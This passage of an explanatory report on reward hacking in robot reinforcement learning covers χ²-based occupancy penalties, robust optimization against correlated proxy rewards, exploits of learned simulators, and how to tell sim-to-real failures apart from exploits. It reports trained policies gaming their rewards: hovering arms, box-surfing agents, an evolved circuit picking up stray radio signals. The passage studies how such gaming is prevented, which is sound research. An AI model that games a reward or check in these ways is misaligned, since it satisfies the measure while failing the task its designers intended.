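Both improvements are measured in standard deviations under the reference policy. χ² ("chi-squared") measures how differently the two policies spend their time. For each state, the calculation squares the new policy's share of time there and divides by the reference policy's share. Adding the results and subtracting 1 gives χ², which is zero when the two policies spend their time identically.

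Suppose the example arm has a reference policy that often drops the cube. Its reward per step is 0.2 while it approaches, 0.8 while it hovers, 1 while it holds the cube and 0 after a drop. The true reward is 1 while it holds the cube and 0 otherwise.

| | Reference policy | Hovering | Better grasping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time approaching | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Time hovering | 10% | 90% | 10% |
| Time holding the cube | 40% | 0% | 60% |
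| Time after a drop | 40% | 0% | 20% |
| Proxy reward per step | 0.50 | 0.74 | 0.70 |
| χ² | 0 | 7.2 | 0.2 |
| Proxy improvement minus penalty | 0 | −0.79 | +0.21 |

Hovering earns more proxy reward than better grasping does, even though the proxy's correlation under the reference policy is high, at 0.87. With the penalty, hovering scores lower than better grasping, because the new policy would spend nearly all its time hovering and the reference policy spends little.

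The usual penalty for language models compares the actions of the two policies instead of the states they reach. For a robot, this can miss large changes. If an arm moves 1 mm further left at each step, its actions barely change, but after 200 steps it is 20 cm from where it would have been.

Laidlaw and colleagues tested both kinds of penalty in three of Pan and colleagues' simulations, in the tomato-watering grid and on a chatbot. A neural network estimated how much more often the new policy visited each situation than the reference policy did. The table gives the median true reward over five runs, and higher is better.

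| Simulation | Reference policy | Proxy, no penalty | Penalty on actions | Penalty on states and actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.29 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.29 | −11.17 |
| Insulin (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −74.8 | −47.6 |
| Tomato grid | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.24 | 9.17 |
| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.94 | Same as for actions |

The penalty prevented the collapse in every simulation, but the resulting policy was not always close to the best possible. In the pandemic simulation, a policy trained on the true reward reached −2.65. Laidlaw and colleagues reported the penalty strength that gave the best true reward, which a designer could not identify without measuring the true reward.

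In *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) consider every reward that has correlation r with the proxy under the reference policy, and train the policy to do well under the worst of them. The solution is again a penalty based on χ², but slightly smaller for a policy whose proxy reward differs from the reference policy's. For hovering in the example above, it guarantees that the true reward falls by at most 0.83 standard deviations, compared with 0.90 from the earlier formula. The actual fall is 0.82.

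In the same five simulations, their policies outperformed the earlier method's under worst-case rewards. They found that policies trained with the earlier method still visited some situations that the reference policy never did, because the network that estimates the visits had too little training. Training it more reduced the problem. In some simulations the network failed to flag any unfamiliar situations, which may mean it can't recognize rare events.

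A second version of the method assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of known terms, as most robot rewards are. It shows which terms a policy is most vulnerable to. Its advantage shrank when the true reward included a term the designer had left out, such as the political cost of pandemic restrictions. The designer must also choose r without knowing the true reward. Liu and colleagues selected values from 0.3 to 0.9.

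These papers don't test either method on a physical robot, and both methods depend heavily on the reference policy. If the reference arm never holds the cube, holding it makes χ² infinite, so the penalty rules out success as well as exploits. A scripted or imitation-trained policy that sometimes succeeds is therefore a better reference than an untrained one. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) instead corrects the proxy reward, and proves that the best policy under the corrected reward does at least as well as the reference policy.

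### Which exploits survive on real hardware

Whether an exploit also works on a real robot depends mainly on its cause. Hovering, standing still and circling require no simulator error, so a real robot can do them too. Luo and colleagues documented the wrong-drawer failures on a real arm as well, and Vamplew's Lego robot reportedly learned to shuttle back and forth on the hardware itself.

Exploits that depend on a simulator's false physics should disappear on a real robot. Dharna and colleagues describe simulated hide-and-seek players that climbed onto a box and "surfed" it to their opponents' shelter, which worked because the simulator let players push themselves along without touching the ground. A real robot standing on a box could not move this way because it would have nothing to push against.

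The risk grows when a neural network replaces the physics engine. *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (2026) describes policies for the four-legged robot ANYmal D that were trained in simulators learned from recordings. The single-network simulators predicted a fall in at most 0.2% of 512 episodes. When actual physics determined the motion, the same policies fell in all 80 episodes. The 10,000 recorded moments contained no falls, so the simulators had no examples of falling to learn from. The policies also reached situations about seven times further from the recordings than those a working policy reached.

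*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* proves a result for learned simulators similar to Skalse and colleagues' first theorem, but finds no matching guarantee for finite lists of policies. Testing a few policies in a learned simulator therefore has even less theoretical support than testing them against a proxy reward.

A policy that works in simulation and fails on hardware has not necessarily exploited anything. In *Overcoming the Sim-to-Real Gap* (2024), a real Franka arm had to push a puck to the edge of a surface. Policies trained in simulation failed, even after training with varied physics, and further training on the real arm failed in all six runs. The reward was above zero only when the puck reached the edge, so the arm could not score well without completing the task, and the policies failed because the simulator was too different from the real arm.

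To tell these cases apart, a designer can calculate the training reward from the real robot's sensor logs. If the reward stays high while the robot fails the task, the exploit also works on the real robot. If reward and task success both drop, the policy probably relied on something in the simulator that the real world lacks. This comparison needs a separate sensor to measure task success.

Real hardware can also offer exploits that no simulator contains. Dharna and colleagues describe an experiment in which simulated evolution rewired a physical circuit to produce a steady 25 kHz signal without the capacitors that normally set the rhythm. One circuit earned a near-perfect score, but Skalse and colleagues explain that it was picking up radio signals from nearby computers instead of generating its own. A robot that learns on hardware could similarly come to rely on a reflection in its camera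 or a slope in the laboratory floor. Moving the robot to another room is an easy way to test for this.
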